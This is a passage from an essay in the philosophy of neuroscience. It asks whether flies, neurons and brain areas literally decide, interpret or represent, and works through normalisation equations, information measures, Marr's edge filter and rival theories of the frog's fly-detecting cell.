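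Drayson objects that a shared equation shows only a shared pattern. Engineers use models of flowing liquids to predict traffic because density and speed are related in similar ways in both, but this doesn't make traffic a liquid. Ratcliff assumed that humans make decisions and built the drift-diffusion model to describe how, so the model did not show that they do. Other models of human decisions include identifying a goal, recalling the options from memory and choosing a rule for comparing them. Researchers have not successfully applied these models to flies, which Drayson counts as evidence against the claim that flies decide as we do.

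Figdor thinks that such models take an idealised and overcomplicated human as the standard. Drayson answers that the drift-diffusion model also started from humans and merely leaves more out. She adds that Figdor sometimes seems to use the model to settle what "decides" refers to, instead of using it as evidence. Anything that fits the equation, including the pollen grain, would then count as deciding, but only because someone has chosen to use the word that way. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, similarly objects that Figdor's defence of Literalism assumes what it has to prove.

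There is more reason to say that the fly decides than that the grain does, but the equation leaves those reasons out. Information about the odours affects where the fly goes, training can change which odour it prefers, and its choice can get it something it needs. These facts are about the whole animal, and the model doesn't describe any part of the fly as deciding. It contains a quantity that accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and neither the quantity nor the threshold decides anything. So scientists who use the model to explain a fly's or a person's decision meet the first of Fodor, Dennett and Lycan's conditions after all.

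To apply the model to a neuron as a decider, a scientist would have to treat the whole neuron as the system. In simple models, a neuron adds up noisy inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. If "the neuron decided to fire" means only this, it may well be true. Figdor's *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up* treats a position of this kind as the strongest rival to Literalism. On this Technical View, scientists speak literally but give a familiar word a new meaning. Figdor asks its defenders for a principled way to separate the two meanings. One way, as with "believes", is to check which conclusions still follow. From "the woman decided to leave" we can infer that she could have stayed, had some reason to go and may come to regret it, but from "the neuron decided to fire" we can infer only that its input reached the threshold.

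### Neurons that "interpret" their inputs

Neuroscientists still describe neurons as agents. In *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova cites a 2009 article titled "Representation of confidence associated with a decision by neurons in the parietal cortex". In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell says a neuron is "actively interpreting" its inputs rather than being passively driven by them, and Peter Ulric Tse says neurons "evaluate" whether signals arrive at the same time.

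Mitchell explains what he means in testable terms. A neuron's connections determine which patterns of input it responds to and which differences between patterns it ignores. Suppose a neuron receives signals from cells A, B and C through connections of strength 2, 1 and 1, and fires if the total is at least 3. It fires when A is active with either B or C, but not when only B and C are active, because their total is 2. In Mitchell's terms, the neuron interprets A with B and A with C the same way. The three strengths and the threshold already determine every response, so "interprets" adds no more here than "believes" did for the edge cell.

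In the same discussion, the philosopher Aliya Rumana describes these facts more cautiously. She describes the conditions under which a neuron fires as a relationship between its structure and its function, and warns that calling them "causes" can mislead. Her description still covers everything that Mitchell's neuron does.

Interpretation also implies the possibility of error, since people can misinterpret a remark. But Mitchell says that the meaning of a pattern just is the effects it has in the system, and if so, a neuron's response cannot get the meaning wrong. He might allow for mistakes by appealing to history, since he also holds that meaning depends on the organism's past and on the evolution of its species. A response could then be wrong if it differed from what the organism had learned. In that case the standard for a correct interpretation would come from the whole organism, which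 Mitchell describes as the agent that uses "its neural machinery to make sense of the world".

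## Describing a part by its inputs and outputs

Three connection strengths and a threshold determine every response of the neuron that Mitchell describes as interpreting its inputs. An input-output description covers only how a part's output depends on its inputs, not what the output means. It can be exact without psychological words, but it can also leave out much of what a scientist wants to know about the part.

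### From tuning curves to normalisation

A tuning curve is a graph of a cell's average firing rate against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. If the "vertical-edge" cell discussed earlier has a bell-shaped tuning curve, this formula fits its 40 spikes a second for a vertical bar and 20 for one that leans by 20 degrees, with *θ* as the angle from vertical in degrees:

rate = 40*e*^(−*θ*²/577)

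The curve predicts about 34 spikes a second at 10 degrees and 2.5 at 40 degrees. These predictions hold only if the bar's brightness and position stay the same, because the curve describes only the effect of angle.

A linear-nonlinear model can take a whole image as its input. Like a connectionist unit, it computes a weighted sum, in this case of the brightness at each point, and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. Suppose a cell weights the brightness of three neighbouring strips by −1, 2 and −1. Its firing rate is ten times the square of the sum when the sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

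| Image | Brightness of the strips | Weighted sum | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright bar in the middle | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Edge | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Even light | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark bar in the middle | 1, 0, 1 | −2 | 0 |

Experimenters can estimate a real cell's weights by showing it a long series of random patterns and averaging the ones that came just before a spike. Places that tend to be bright in those patterns have positive weights.

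In this model, a stimulus that adds nothing to the weighted sum cannot affect the response. Many cells in the visual cortex do not behave like this. A pattern of stripes at right angles to a cell's preferred angle may produce no response by itself, yet weaken the response to preferred stripes shown at the same time. Researchers explain this by divisive normalisation. Each cell has a drive, which is its own weighted input, and its response is that drive divided by a total that includes the drives of other cells. One version is

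response = *d*²/(10² + sum of all squared drives)

where *d* is the cell's own drive, which the sum also includes. A cell with a drive of 10 and no active neighbours responds at 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5 of its maximum. If a neighbour has a drive of 20, the response falls to 100/(100 + 100 + 400) = 0.17, although the cell's own drive is the same as before.

| Drive of cell | Drive of neighbour | Response of cell | Response of neighbour |
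|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When the neighbour's drive is twice the cell's, the neighbour's response is four times as large. Increasing the contrast of an image raises all the drives together but hardly changes the responses, so later cells can recognise the same pattern at high and low contrast. The equation also predicts that a neighbour with a drive of 20 raises the drive the cell needs to reach half its maximum response from 10 to about 22. Recordings from the visual cortex show shifts of this kind.

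The same equation, with different constants, fits cells in the fruit fly's smell system and light-sensitive cells in the retina. It also fits cells in a monkey's parietal cortex whose response rises with the juice the monkey will earn by looking at a certain spot and falls with the juice offered at other spots. The biology behind the equation varies, however. The inhibitory chemical GABA is important for normalisation in the fly but seems to matter little in a mammal's primary visual cortex. Louie and Glimcher (2019) conclude that evolution has conserved the form of the computation rather than a particular mechanism.

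Researchers have extended the equation to attention by multiplying the drives of cells that respond to the attended place. Suppose two cells each have a drive of 20, so each response is 400/900 = 0.44. If the animal attends to the first cell's part of the scene, doubling that cell's drive, the responses become 0.76 and 0.19. This account uses "attends" only for the animal and describes the change in the cell as a doubling of its drive.

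### What measures of information add

A tuning curve gives a cell's average response to each stimulus, but not how well an observer could tell the stimuli apart from single responses. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, measures this in bits. The entropy of a set of possibilities is the average uncertainty about which one will occur. If each possibility has probability *p*, the entropy is

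*H* = sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*)

If a light appears equally often on the left and right, the entropy of its position, a measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit. The mutual information between the light's position and a cell's response is the amount by which knowing the response reduces this uncertainty. Suppose the cell fires on 90% of trials when the light is on the left and 10% when it is on the right. An observer who knows whether the cell fired can be 90% sure of the side. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

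A cell with the opposite preference would also provide 0.53 bits, because the measure is the same whichever response goes with which side. The measure depends on how often each stimulus occurs, so if the light appeared on the left in only 10% of trials, the first cell would provide 0.21 bits, even though it responded to each side as before.

Neuroscientists treat the rate at which a neuron carries information about a stimulus as a measure of its performance. Rathkopf argues that a high rate would not be an ability of the neuron if carrying information meant only being correlated with the stimulus, as many writers assume, because correlations are practically everywhere in a network like the brain. Neuroscientists also calculate a neuron's coding efficiency, roughly the share of the variation in its spikes that carries information about the stimulus. The cricket neuron mentioned earlier transmits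 more than twice as many bits per second as the frog neuron, but its efficiency is 50%, compared with 90% for the frog neuron.

Experimenters can measure performance only with stimuli that suit the neuron. They often assume that the most suitable stimulus is the one about which the neuron transmits the most information. Rathkopf notes that this assumption is disputable. Levy and Baxter suggested in 2002 that evolution maximises information relative to the energy used, so the most suitable stimulus might be a different one. There is also some risk of circularity, because if researchers choose a stimulus for its high rate of information transmission, that rate is not independent evidence that the neuron evolved to handle the stimulus.

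The amount of information also depends on the receiver. In Rathkopf's example, terrorists hide a code in a picture of a puppy. The file might contain two megabytes for the modem that downloads it, but only one bit for someone who just needs to know whether to attack or wait. He concludes that a claim about a neuron's information rate, if it describes an ability, presupposes that the neuron belongs to a system that handles meaningful information, but not that the neuron's own spikes have a particular meaning.

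Anyone can calculate the 0.53 bits from probabilities alone, without deciding what the cell is for, so an input-output description can include that number and remain free of meaning. Rathkopf's conclusion applies once someone claims that the number shows how well the cell does its job. Without that claim, the number adds little to the 90% and 10% it is calculated from, except a common scale for comparing cells that respond in very different ways.

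### Choosing the parts and the stimuli

An input-output description needs a boundary, because a signal is an input only if it comes from outside the component. Cao reasons in *Signaling in the Brain* that if the brain's function is to process signals, its functional units are whatever sends and receives them, so she compares neurons with synapses and glia. She also asks whether signalling will still be the best model of the brain if neuroscientists stop treating neurons as its basic units. Rathkopf points out that some neuroscientists think much of the brain's information transmission happens in dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. If so, current estimates of information rates are wrong.

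Researchers still dispute the evidence about glia. In 1997 Andrea Volterra and his colleagues found that astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells, respond to neurons with waves of calcium. According to Nautilus' *These Cells Spark Electricity in the Brain. They're Not Neurons*, more than 100 papers between 2000 and 2012 reported that astrocytes can communicate through synapses, but in 2014 researchers discovered a flaw in one of the main types of mice used in this work. Volterra has since presented new evidence that some astrocytes do take part in this communication. NYU Langone Health's *Discovery Offers New View of How the Brain Communicates* reports that astrocytes also form their own networks, which reach specific astrocytes elsewhere in the brain and sometimes link areas that neurons do not.

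If astrocytes affect how neurons respond, a description that mentions only neurons leaves out some of the inputs. Suppose an astrocyte could raise the constant in the normalisation equation from 10 to 20. A cell with a drive of 10 would then respond at 100/(400 + 100) = 0.2 instead of 0.5, although no neuron's drive had changed. An experimenter who recorded only neurons would probably attribute the difference to noise.

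Researchers also have to choose what to count as the output. The Transmitter's *It's time to examine neural coding from the message's point of view* considers whether neural messages might consist of precisely timed patterns of spikes, or of many neurons firing in synchrony. Two cells might each fire 20 times a second, sometimes together and sometimes alternately. A third cell that fires only when two spikes arrive almost at once would fire 20 times a second in the first case and never in the second. The tuning curves of the first two cells would not show this difference, because their firing rates are the same in both cases.

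Even with the right parts and outputs, a description that fits one set of stimuli may fail for another. Some cells in the visual cortex respond weakly to one pattern of stripes and strongly to another, and less strongly when the two appear together. A simple form of normalisation can reproduce this. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the contrasts of the two patterns and suppose that

spikes per second = (60*c*₁ + 10*c*₂)/(10 + *c*₁ + *c*₂)

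At a contrast of 20, the first pattern alone produces 40 spikes a second and the second alone produces about 7. The formula gives 28 for both together, although adding the separate responses would predict about 47. The second pattern excites the cell when it appears alone and suppresses it when the first is also there, so neither "excites" nor "suppresses" correctly describes its effect in general.

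Cells in the auditory cortex pose a similar problem, because the weights that researchers estimate for a cell seem to change with the set of sounds they use. Normalisation accounts for some of these changes as well, but researchers could not have learned this from the original sounds. The normalisation equation may also have to change when someone tries a new kind of stimulus.

### Where the output goes

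Even a correct description of a cell's response to every stimulus would not show what the cell is for. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to work out the curvature of surfaces from images of simple shaded shapes. The units' receptive fields, the patterns of light that excited them, were surprisingly similar to those of cells in the visual cortex. Researchers commonly took those cells for edge or bar detectors and had not previously associated them with shading.

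The three-strip cell with weights of −1, 2 and −1 shows how one pattern of responses can fit both jobs. If the brightness of the strips rises evenly, as in 1, 2, 3, the weighted sum is 0. If the rise levels off, as in 1, 3, 4, the sum is 1 and the cell fires 10 times a second. Brightness can level off where a surface curves, so the cell could help to detect either bars or curves. We can't tell which from its weights, because that depends on how later cells use its signals.

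Lehky and Sejnowski call a neuron's connections to later stages of processing its projective field. An input-output description of a single cell leaves these connections out. Researchers can include them without using psychological words by describing the next cells in the same way, and then the cells after those, but this makes the description much longer.

Even for a single cell, a full table of responses can be too long to write down. If a cell has 1,000 inputs that can each be on or off, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰¹. If a linear-nonlinear model fits the cell, 1,000 weights and a short formula can replace the table. For a region with millions of cells, a list of all the weights might predict every response and still be far too long for anyone to learn from. Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor of their chip exactly, but an engineer explains the chip in terms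 of registers and adders.

Rathkopf uses the discovery of myelin's function to show what a compact explanation can achieve. Myelin is a fatty layer around some nerve fibres, with gaps at intervals. In 1949 Huxley and Stämpfli showed that this arrangement makes signals travel faster along the fibre. That one fact explained both why the layer has gaps and why it is made of an insulating material. A table of the signals entering and leaving the fibre would have recorded their speed without explaining either feature.

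### Roles that depend on context

When a part seems to do different things in different circumstances, researchers can describe its role separately for each. Philosophers including Colin Klein, Joseph McCaffrey and Daniel Burnston have explored this idea. For example, the location and inference theories contradict each other if each describes the only function of the hippocampus, but they are compatible if one applies while a rat searches for the hidden platform and the other while it learns about smells.

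A context-relative description predicts what a part will contribute when the same context occurs again, but it predicts much less about a new context. Rathkopf argues that experimenters can invent endless tasks, so a list of roles for different tasks would never be complete. Such a list would also not explain why the hippocampus has its unusual layered structure.

A more general label shortens the list but may apply to too many parts. "Predicting sequences" covers many of the tasks that involve the hippocampus. However, Karl Friston and others have proposed almost the same function for the whole brain, so the label does not explain what is distinctive about the hippocampus. "Sensorimotor integration", the label Friston and Price gave the fusiform area, has the same problem.

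Rathkopf's own solution is to describe a whole region by its inputs and outputs, in the form "area A transforms signal S in manner W". The transformation should be mathematical, like those in Egan's account, and should not mention any task. His example is a theory by Levy, Hocking and Wu that describes the hippocampus as the "associator of last resort", which associates input patterns with too little in common statistically for other regions to associate. In their model, this ability depends on how densely the cells are connected and how strongly they inhibit one another, so the description helps to explain the anatomy. But it loses a direct connection with behaviour, so a doctor could not tell from it alone whether a patient with a damaged hippocampus would forget the way home.

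Divisive normalisation suggests that a description can depend on context without becoming an endless list of cases. A cell with a drive of 10 responds at 0.5 in one context and 0.17 in another, but the same equation covers both, along with every other level of activity in the cell's neighbours. This works because the context enters the equation as a number that researchers can measure. A context such as "searching for a platform" is much harder to express as a measurable number.

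### Profiles across many tasks

Michael Anderson describes a brain region by its functional fingerprint, a profile of how often, or how strongly, the region is active in many types of task. This doesn't require a single label for the region or a separate role for each context. Suppose one region is active in 60% of experiments on attention, 50% of those on working memory and 10% of those on language, while another is active in 60%, 10% and 50%. Someone who knew only the experiments on attention might call both of them attention areas. Their fingerprints distinguish them, and predict that a new experiment on working memory is five times as likely to activate the first region as the second.

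Real brain regions have such varied profiles. In 2000 Roberto Cabeza and Lars Nyberg reviewed 275 brain-imaging studies and found that parietal area 7 was consistently active in tasks involving attention, the perception of space, imagery and several kinds of memory. Most researchers had attributed this activity to whatever they were studying, such as attention or working memory.

A fingerprint shows when a region is active but not what it does. In the imaginary system for recognising people, the finder and the judge would both be active whenever a familiar face appeared. Their fingerprints for face tasks would therefore be the same, although one locates faces and the other compares lists of numbers. A fingerprint also depends on how researchers classify tasks. If they merged attention and working memory into one category, the two regions above would look more alike.

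Some brain activity may not belong to any task. Rathkopf cites Marcus Raichle's finding that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and that a demanding task increases the brain's consumption by only about 5%. Raichle concludes that much of what the brain does responds to internal demands. Energy use is indirect evidence, since some of that energy may only keep cells ready to respond. But if Raichle is right, a profile that listed only tasks would omit a large part of what a region does.

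Fingerprints can still help researchers find a more informative description. Penner-Wilger and Anderson looked for an operation that might serve to represent both fingers and numbers, and proposed an "array of pointers", a set of markers that each direct processing to something else. Unlike the fingerprint, this hypothesis describes what the region does to its inputs in both cases.

### Trajectories of whole populations

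Many cells respond differently to the same input depending on what happened earlier. To capture this, researchers can describe a whole population by its path through activation space, as Churchland, Shenoy and colleagues did for the motor cortex. In general, such a description has the form

next state = *F*(current state, current input)

where the state is the activity of all the cells at one moment, and *F* is a fixed rule.

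A pair of cells shows what this adds. At each step, a cell's new activity is 1.5 times its old activity, minus the other cell's old activity, plus any outside input. Results below 0 are set to 0, and those above 1 are set to 1. If both cells start at 0 and the first receives a brief input of 1, the pair moves to (1, 0) and stays there after the input ends. If the second cell receives the input instead, the pair moves to (0, 1) and stays there.

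A tuning curve cannot represent this properly. If both histories are equally common, the first cell's average activity without input is 0.5, but its activity on any one occasion is either 0 or 1. The rule for the pair gives the correct value each time. It also predicts what would happen from states that do not normally occur. From (0.8, 0.6), for example, the pair would move to (0.6, 0.1), then to (0.8, 0), and then settle at (1, 0). Experimenters could test such a prediction by stimulating the cells and recording what happens next.

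This approach loses information about individual cells. A thousand cells that each contributed a little to both activities could follow a path of the same shape, so the path alone can't be used to predict what would happen if one cell died. Researchers also usually reduce the activity of a large population to a few dimensions before describing its path, and the activity they leave out may affect behaviour.

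A population's state can be easier to name than the activity of its cells. If a light on the left had excited the first cell, an observer might describe the state (1, 0) as a memory that the light was on the left. But the rule would be the same if a sound or a stray current in the electrode had excited the cell.

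## Describing a part by the function it computes or by a limited content

An exact rule for a part's responses can leave open what the part contributes to seeing, reaching or feeding. Scientists can say more without ascribing beliefs to the part. They can give a function-theoretic description, which identifies the mathematical function the part computes. Or they can ascribe a limited content to the part, such as "dark and moving here", which can be true or false of the animal's surroundings but falls far short of a belief.

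### Marr's filter for finding edges

In a photograph of a white cup on a dark table, the brightness changes abruptly along the cup's outline. A system that can find such changes has made a start on finding the cup. In *Theory of edge detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) proposed finding them by smoothing the image, taking its second derivative and marking where the result changes sign.

The first derivative of brightness is how quickly it changes from point to point, and the second derivative is how quickly that rate changes. On the way from dark to bright, brightness rises faster and faster and then levels off, so the second derivative is positive and then negative. The point where it changes sign is a zero-crossing.

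We can show the method with a row of eight points. To smooth the row, we add each point's two neighbours to twice its own value and divide by four. We then take the second difference of the smoothed values in place of a second derivative, adding each value's two neighbours and subtracting twice the value itself.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
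| Smoothed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second difference | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The sign changes between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. Smoothing guards against fine-grained noise. Suppose every other point is one unit too bright and the points between them one unit too dark. Without smoothing, the second differences along an evenly lit stretch would alternate between 4 and −4, with a zero-crossing between every two neighboring points. Smoothing cancels this pattern completely.

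For a whole image the formula is

output = ∇²(*G* ∗ *I*)

*G*(*x*, *y*) = *e*^(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2*σ*²)/(2π*σ*²)

Here *I* is the brightness of the image and *G* is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights whose width depends on *σ*. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here replaces the brightness at each point with a weighted average of the brightness around it. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. Both steps are weighted sums, so a single filter can do both. In the row of eight points, the filter's weights are ¼, 0, −½, 0 and ¼.

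Brightness can change over a very short distance or across half the image, and no single filter width suits both. *Implementation of a Theory of Edge Detection* describes a program that uses filters of several sizes and combines their zero-crossings into a fuller description of the changes in the image. Some zero-crossings do not lie on anything we would call an edge, so *Zero Crossing Detector*, a teaching page, recommends thinking of the method as a feature detector rather than specifically an edge detector.

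### Egan on mathematical content

If the filter does not always find edges, what does it detect? Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, answers that its essential description is mathematical. The filter computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian-smoothed input, and it would still do so in a world where light behaved differently. It would also do so in an auditory system, where its input would be the loudness at successive pitches instead of the brightness at successive points.

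The three-strip cell from the previous section, with weights of −1, 2 and −1, computes a second difference with the sign reversed, then clips and squares the result. Its responses alone could not show whether it helped to detect bars or curved surfaces, but this mathematical description is correct in both cases.

A function-theoretic description also gives more information than a record of inputs and outputs. Anyone who knows that a filter computes a second derivative can predict, without further tests, that it will produce no output when brightness rises evenly. The description can also show that two parts together represent one quantity. Firing rates cannot be negative, so a brain might use one cell for positive values of the filter's output and another for negative values. Separate records of the two cells would not show that they represent the same quantity.

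In Egan's terms, the states of such a device have mathematical content. The inputs represent the numbers that go into the function, and the outputs represent its values. She thinks this is the only content the states have essentially.

Her other example is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching. The brain first computes where the hand is, partly from the angles of the joints. It then subtracts the hand's position from the target's and converts the difference into changes of joint angle. If the hand is 10 centimetres to the right and 20 ahead, and a cup is 25 to the right and 50 ahead, the difference is 15 to the right and 30 ahead. A sailor could use the same subtraction to work out a course to buried treasure from the positions of the ship and the treasure relative to home port. "She wants the cup" explains why a woman reaches, but it doesn't describe the part that helps to guide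 her hand, which subtracts one pair of numbers from another.

Vision scientists nevertheless say that parts of the visual system represent edges. Egan, whose 2025 book is titled *Deflating Mental Representation*, calls such statements a gloss, added to show how the mathematics helps explain seeing. She imagines a planet where light behaves so differently that the same device responds to shadows instead of edges, and where tracking shadows helps animals see. A textbook for both planets could say that the device represents "edgedows", a category covering both edges and shadows. This description would be as accurate as the original, but readers would need an appendix for each planet to learn how the device helps anyone see. The choice of "edge" therefore depends partly on what readers want explained.

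Egan accepts that a function alone does not explain why computing it helps an animal. Many functions would be useless to a frog or a person, and the filter's formula does not show that this one is useful. Egan therefore includes general facts about the animal's normal surroundings in the theory itself. For example, sharp changes in brightness that coincide at several scales usually have a physical cause, such as the boundary of an object. Together, the function and these facts explain how the filter contributes to vision.

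A critic could reply that edges then belong to the theory and not just to the gloss. Egan can answer that the theory needs the claim that sharp changes in brightness usually lie on boundaries, but not the claim that the filter's output means "boundary", although the second claim is a convenient way to summarise the explanation.

Egan's account also treats error as relative to a task. In poor light, someone may take a shadow for the edge of a step. The filter has computed its usual function correctly, and we call the result a mistake only because it did not help the person see what was there. Noam Chomsky would leave notions such as error out of the science. Egan answers that scientists set out to explain an ability, such as seeing what is where, and an ability can succeed or fail.

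### What a state indicates

If content is only a gloss, nothing about the part itself makes one gloss right and another wrong. Other philosophers have looked for facts that would settle which gloss is right. The simplest proposal is the Churchlands' calibrational content, whatever a state reliably indicates. RAIN-LIKELY can also have translational content, because we can translate the umbrella program's symbols systematically into English.

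According to Clark, if the brain has no sentence-like code, scientists will have to assign contents to its subsystems mainly by calibration. They can do this for each subsystem separately, so the brain could contain many kinds of representation with no common code.

If a state's calibrational content is whatever it reliably indicates, it is hard for the state to be wrong. Suppose a thermometer's scale has slipped, so that the alcohol reaches the 0°C mark when the temperature is 2°C. Alcohol at that height reliably indicates 2°C, so 2°C is its calibrational content. The only error is in the printed number, and brain cells have no such labels. A state can also reliably indicate several things at once. A cell that indicates a bright patch next to a dark one may also indicate the boundary of an object, and reliable indication alone doesn't determine which of these is the cell's content.

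### Content from biological function

Teleosemantics tries to solve both problems by tying content to biological function. A trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. One call makes the monkeys run into trees to escape leopards, another makes them look up for eagles, and a third makes them look down for snakes. On this account, the second call means "eagle" because looking up protects the monkeys when there is an eagle.

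Ruth Millikan, one of the first to develop the theory, distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, which responds to it. Both can be parts of the same animal. Papineau sets out the general pattern as follows:

1. A consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B.
2. The consumer's biological function is to achieve an end E.
3. R's content is the condition C that ensures that B will achieve E.

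The state can then be wrong, even most of the time. Suppose that missing an eagle is 200 times as bad for a monkey as the effort of looking up. Looking up is worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is above 1 in 200, so natural selection could favour monkeys that also called at clouds and aeroplanes. The call would be a poor indicator of eagles but would still mean "eagle", because the monkeys gain nothing by looking up at a cloud.

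### Fly, food or small dark moving thing?

The standard test case is the frog, whose optic nerve contains fibres that respond to small dark moving objects. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) uses a simplified version in which activity in one cell, R, makes the frog's tongue dart to a particular place. A passing fly usually sets R off, but a moving pellet on a fine wire can too.

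Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether R represents flies or small dark things. If nearly all the small dark things around ancestral frogs were flies, any frog that caught one kind of thing also caught the other. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and dark.

But if nutrition determines what R means, R could just as well mean "stomach filler" or "source of nutrients", since catching a fly helps only if the frog swallows it and the nutrients reach its blood. Papineau answers with Karen Neander's idea that each component has its own specific function. The heart's is to pump blood, and it has still done its job if the blood carries too little oxygen because the lungs have failed. Similarly, the system that aims the tongue has done its job once it has caught the fly,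 even if the frog fails to swallow it. R belongs to that system, so Papineau concludes that it represents a flying insect in a certain direction.

Neander concluded that R represents something small and dark. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has no faulty part, so she saw no reason to call R mistaken. She ties a state's content to what the animal can detect and tell apart, and supports this with research on how toads pick out their prey.

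Shea thinks content should instead explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. He looks for the correlation that explains, as directly as possible, how the animal achieves an outcome that evolution or learning has favoured. R correlates with patterns of light on the retina, but these help explain how the frog catches flies only because they correlate with flies. The correlation between R and flies explains the frog's success directly. He rejects the broader content "something worth eating" because the frog has other mechanisms for other prey, and giving them all the same content would hide their differences. The content also includes a location, because each cell sends the tongue to a different place.

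| Account | What determines R's content | R's content | Is R wrong about a pellet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrational | What R reliably indicates | Small dark moving thing, among others | No |
| Millikan | The condition that explains how the response helped frogs survive | Food or a flying insect | Yes |
| Papineau | The condition in which the tongue-aiming system does its own job | Flying insect in a certain direction | Yes |
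| Neander | What the frog can tell apart | Small dark thing | No |
| Shea | The correlation that directly explains successful catches | Something like a fly at a certain place | Yes |
| Egan | Partly what scientists want to explain | No single correct answer | Only relative to feeding |

Suppose that insects make up 90% of the small dark moving things in one pond and 10% in another. A frog that snaps at 1,000 of these things and never misses catches 900 insects in the first pond and 100 in the second. Shea objects that Neander's account explains such failures badly, because it makes R accurate every time in both ponds. If the content is "fly", R is inaccurate 900 times in the second pond, which accounts for the frog's hunger. To explain why R is inaccurate so often, we also need to know that it responds to anything small, dark and moving, so a full explanation uses both descriptions. This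 supports Egan's suggestion that looking for the single correct content is "something of a fool's errand".

Paul Pietroski imagines a case in which these theories assign contents further from what the animal senses. Simple creatures called kimus evolve an attraction to red things, which leads them up hills towards the red sun and away from snorfs, predators that cannot climb well. No kimu can recognise a snorf. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the kimus' inner state represents red, but Shea accepts that it represents the direction free of snorfs. Papineau argues that this seems strange only because we imagine kimus with ordinary colour vision. If they also used the state to find apples and avoid blood, its content could well be "red", since redness would matter to all these tasks. On his account, a state's content comes closer to the meaning of an ordinary colour word as the animal uses the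 state for more purposes.

### Evidence for information, format and use

Researchers also use "represents" for claims that need different evidence. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claims that a state carries information, that this information is useful and in a usable format, and that the system uses it.

To show only that a state carries information, a researcher needs a correlation that is not a coincidence. A person's heart rate represents how excited she is in this sense. Such a representation cannot be wrong, for the same reason as with the thermometer. If a brain area responds equally to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, it carries information about "face or face-like socket", so its response to a socket is not an error.

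Claims about format need a different test, because processing can make information easier to use without adding any. The cells *a* and *b* discussed earlier together carry all the information about whether exactly one of two signals is present, but a readout cell that only adds up weighted activities needs the third cell, *ab*, to extract it. *ab* adds no information, since *a* and *b* determine its activity. Similarly, signals from the retina contain information about which objects are in view, and later stages of vision make it easier to use. Researchers usually test for this by training a linear decoder, which also adds up weighted activities. Baker and colleagues point out that such a test depends on assumptions about which tasks matter to the animal and what its later cells can compute.

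Researchers usually have to intervene to show that an animal uses the information. Electrically stimulating area MT, a visual area of the brain, changes a monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving, so activity in MT affects the judgement and doesn't just correlate with the movement. Sometimes a well-chosen stimulus is enough. If frogs hunt cardboard cutouts that share only the rough shape and movement of worms, they presumably rely on those features to detect prey, although an artificial stimulus might engage a different mechanism from the usual one.

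For Marr's filter, a correlation would show that some cell's activity varies with changes in brightness, and a decoder could show that edge positions are easy to read from a group of such cells. Only an intervention on those cells that changed what the animal saw would show that the animal uses them to see edges. Egan likewise thinks a reliable correlation does not justify even the gloss unless the device uses the state in a way that helps with the task.

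Evidence of use does not settle what the frog's tectum represents. Researchers have known for decades that the tectum responds to moving dark spots and controls the capture of prey, but Baker and colleagues note that its content could still be closer to "frog food" or to "small moving objects". They cite an article Millikan published on the question in 2024. Use is also not always the right thing to look for. Someone may memorise a foreign phrase by its sound and only later learn to respond to its meaning. Until then, the stored phrase has little effect on what she does, although it may help her learn.

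In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked researchers which of these notions they think about and which they publish about. Some said they think about use but publish about usable format, or think about usable format but publish about information, and none reported the reverse.

### Putting limited contents into words

The word "fly" could mislead even if every experiment supported it as the content of R. A person who thinks there is a fly in front of her can conclude that there is an insect in front of her, or wonder whether it has been on the food. R supports no such thoughts. Papineau reports physiological evidence that even the rest of the frog's brain cannot use the information in this way. Separate channels guide catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats, and none has access to the information that guides the others.

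Shea deliberately uses the loose word "flyish" because nothing about R determines whether it represents a biological group, such as flying insects, or any nutritious flying object. He leaves open whether R has several closely related contents or one precise content for which we have no word, and he expects such looseness in simple systems.

R has no part that stands for flies and no part that stands for the place, so the frog needs activity in a different cell to represent a fly elsewhere. The grammar of "There is a fly at that place" can therefore mislead too, because its separate words for the fly and the place suggest that the frog could think of the same fly somewhere else. A sentence with separate parts fits a honeybee's dance slightly better, because the dance indicates the direction and distance of nectar by features that vary independently. With 20 directions and 10 distances, a bee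 could produce 200 different dances. Shea counts this as only a very limited form of the generality found in human thought, since it combines only directions with distances.

An English sentence also usually has to be either a statement or a command. R's activity depends on what is in front of the frog and also sends out the tongue, so "fly there" and "strike there" describe it equally well. The first makes R sound like a belief, and the second makes it sound like an intention. A more modest description, such as "dark and moving here", still suggests too much, because a person who understands "dark" can also apply it to a room or a coat.

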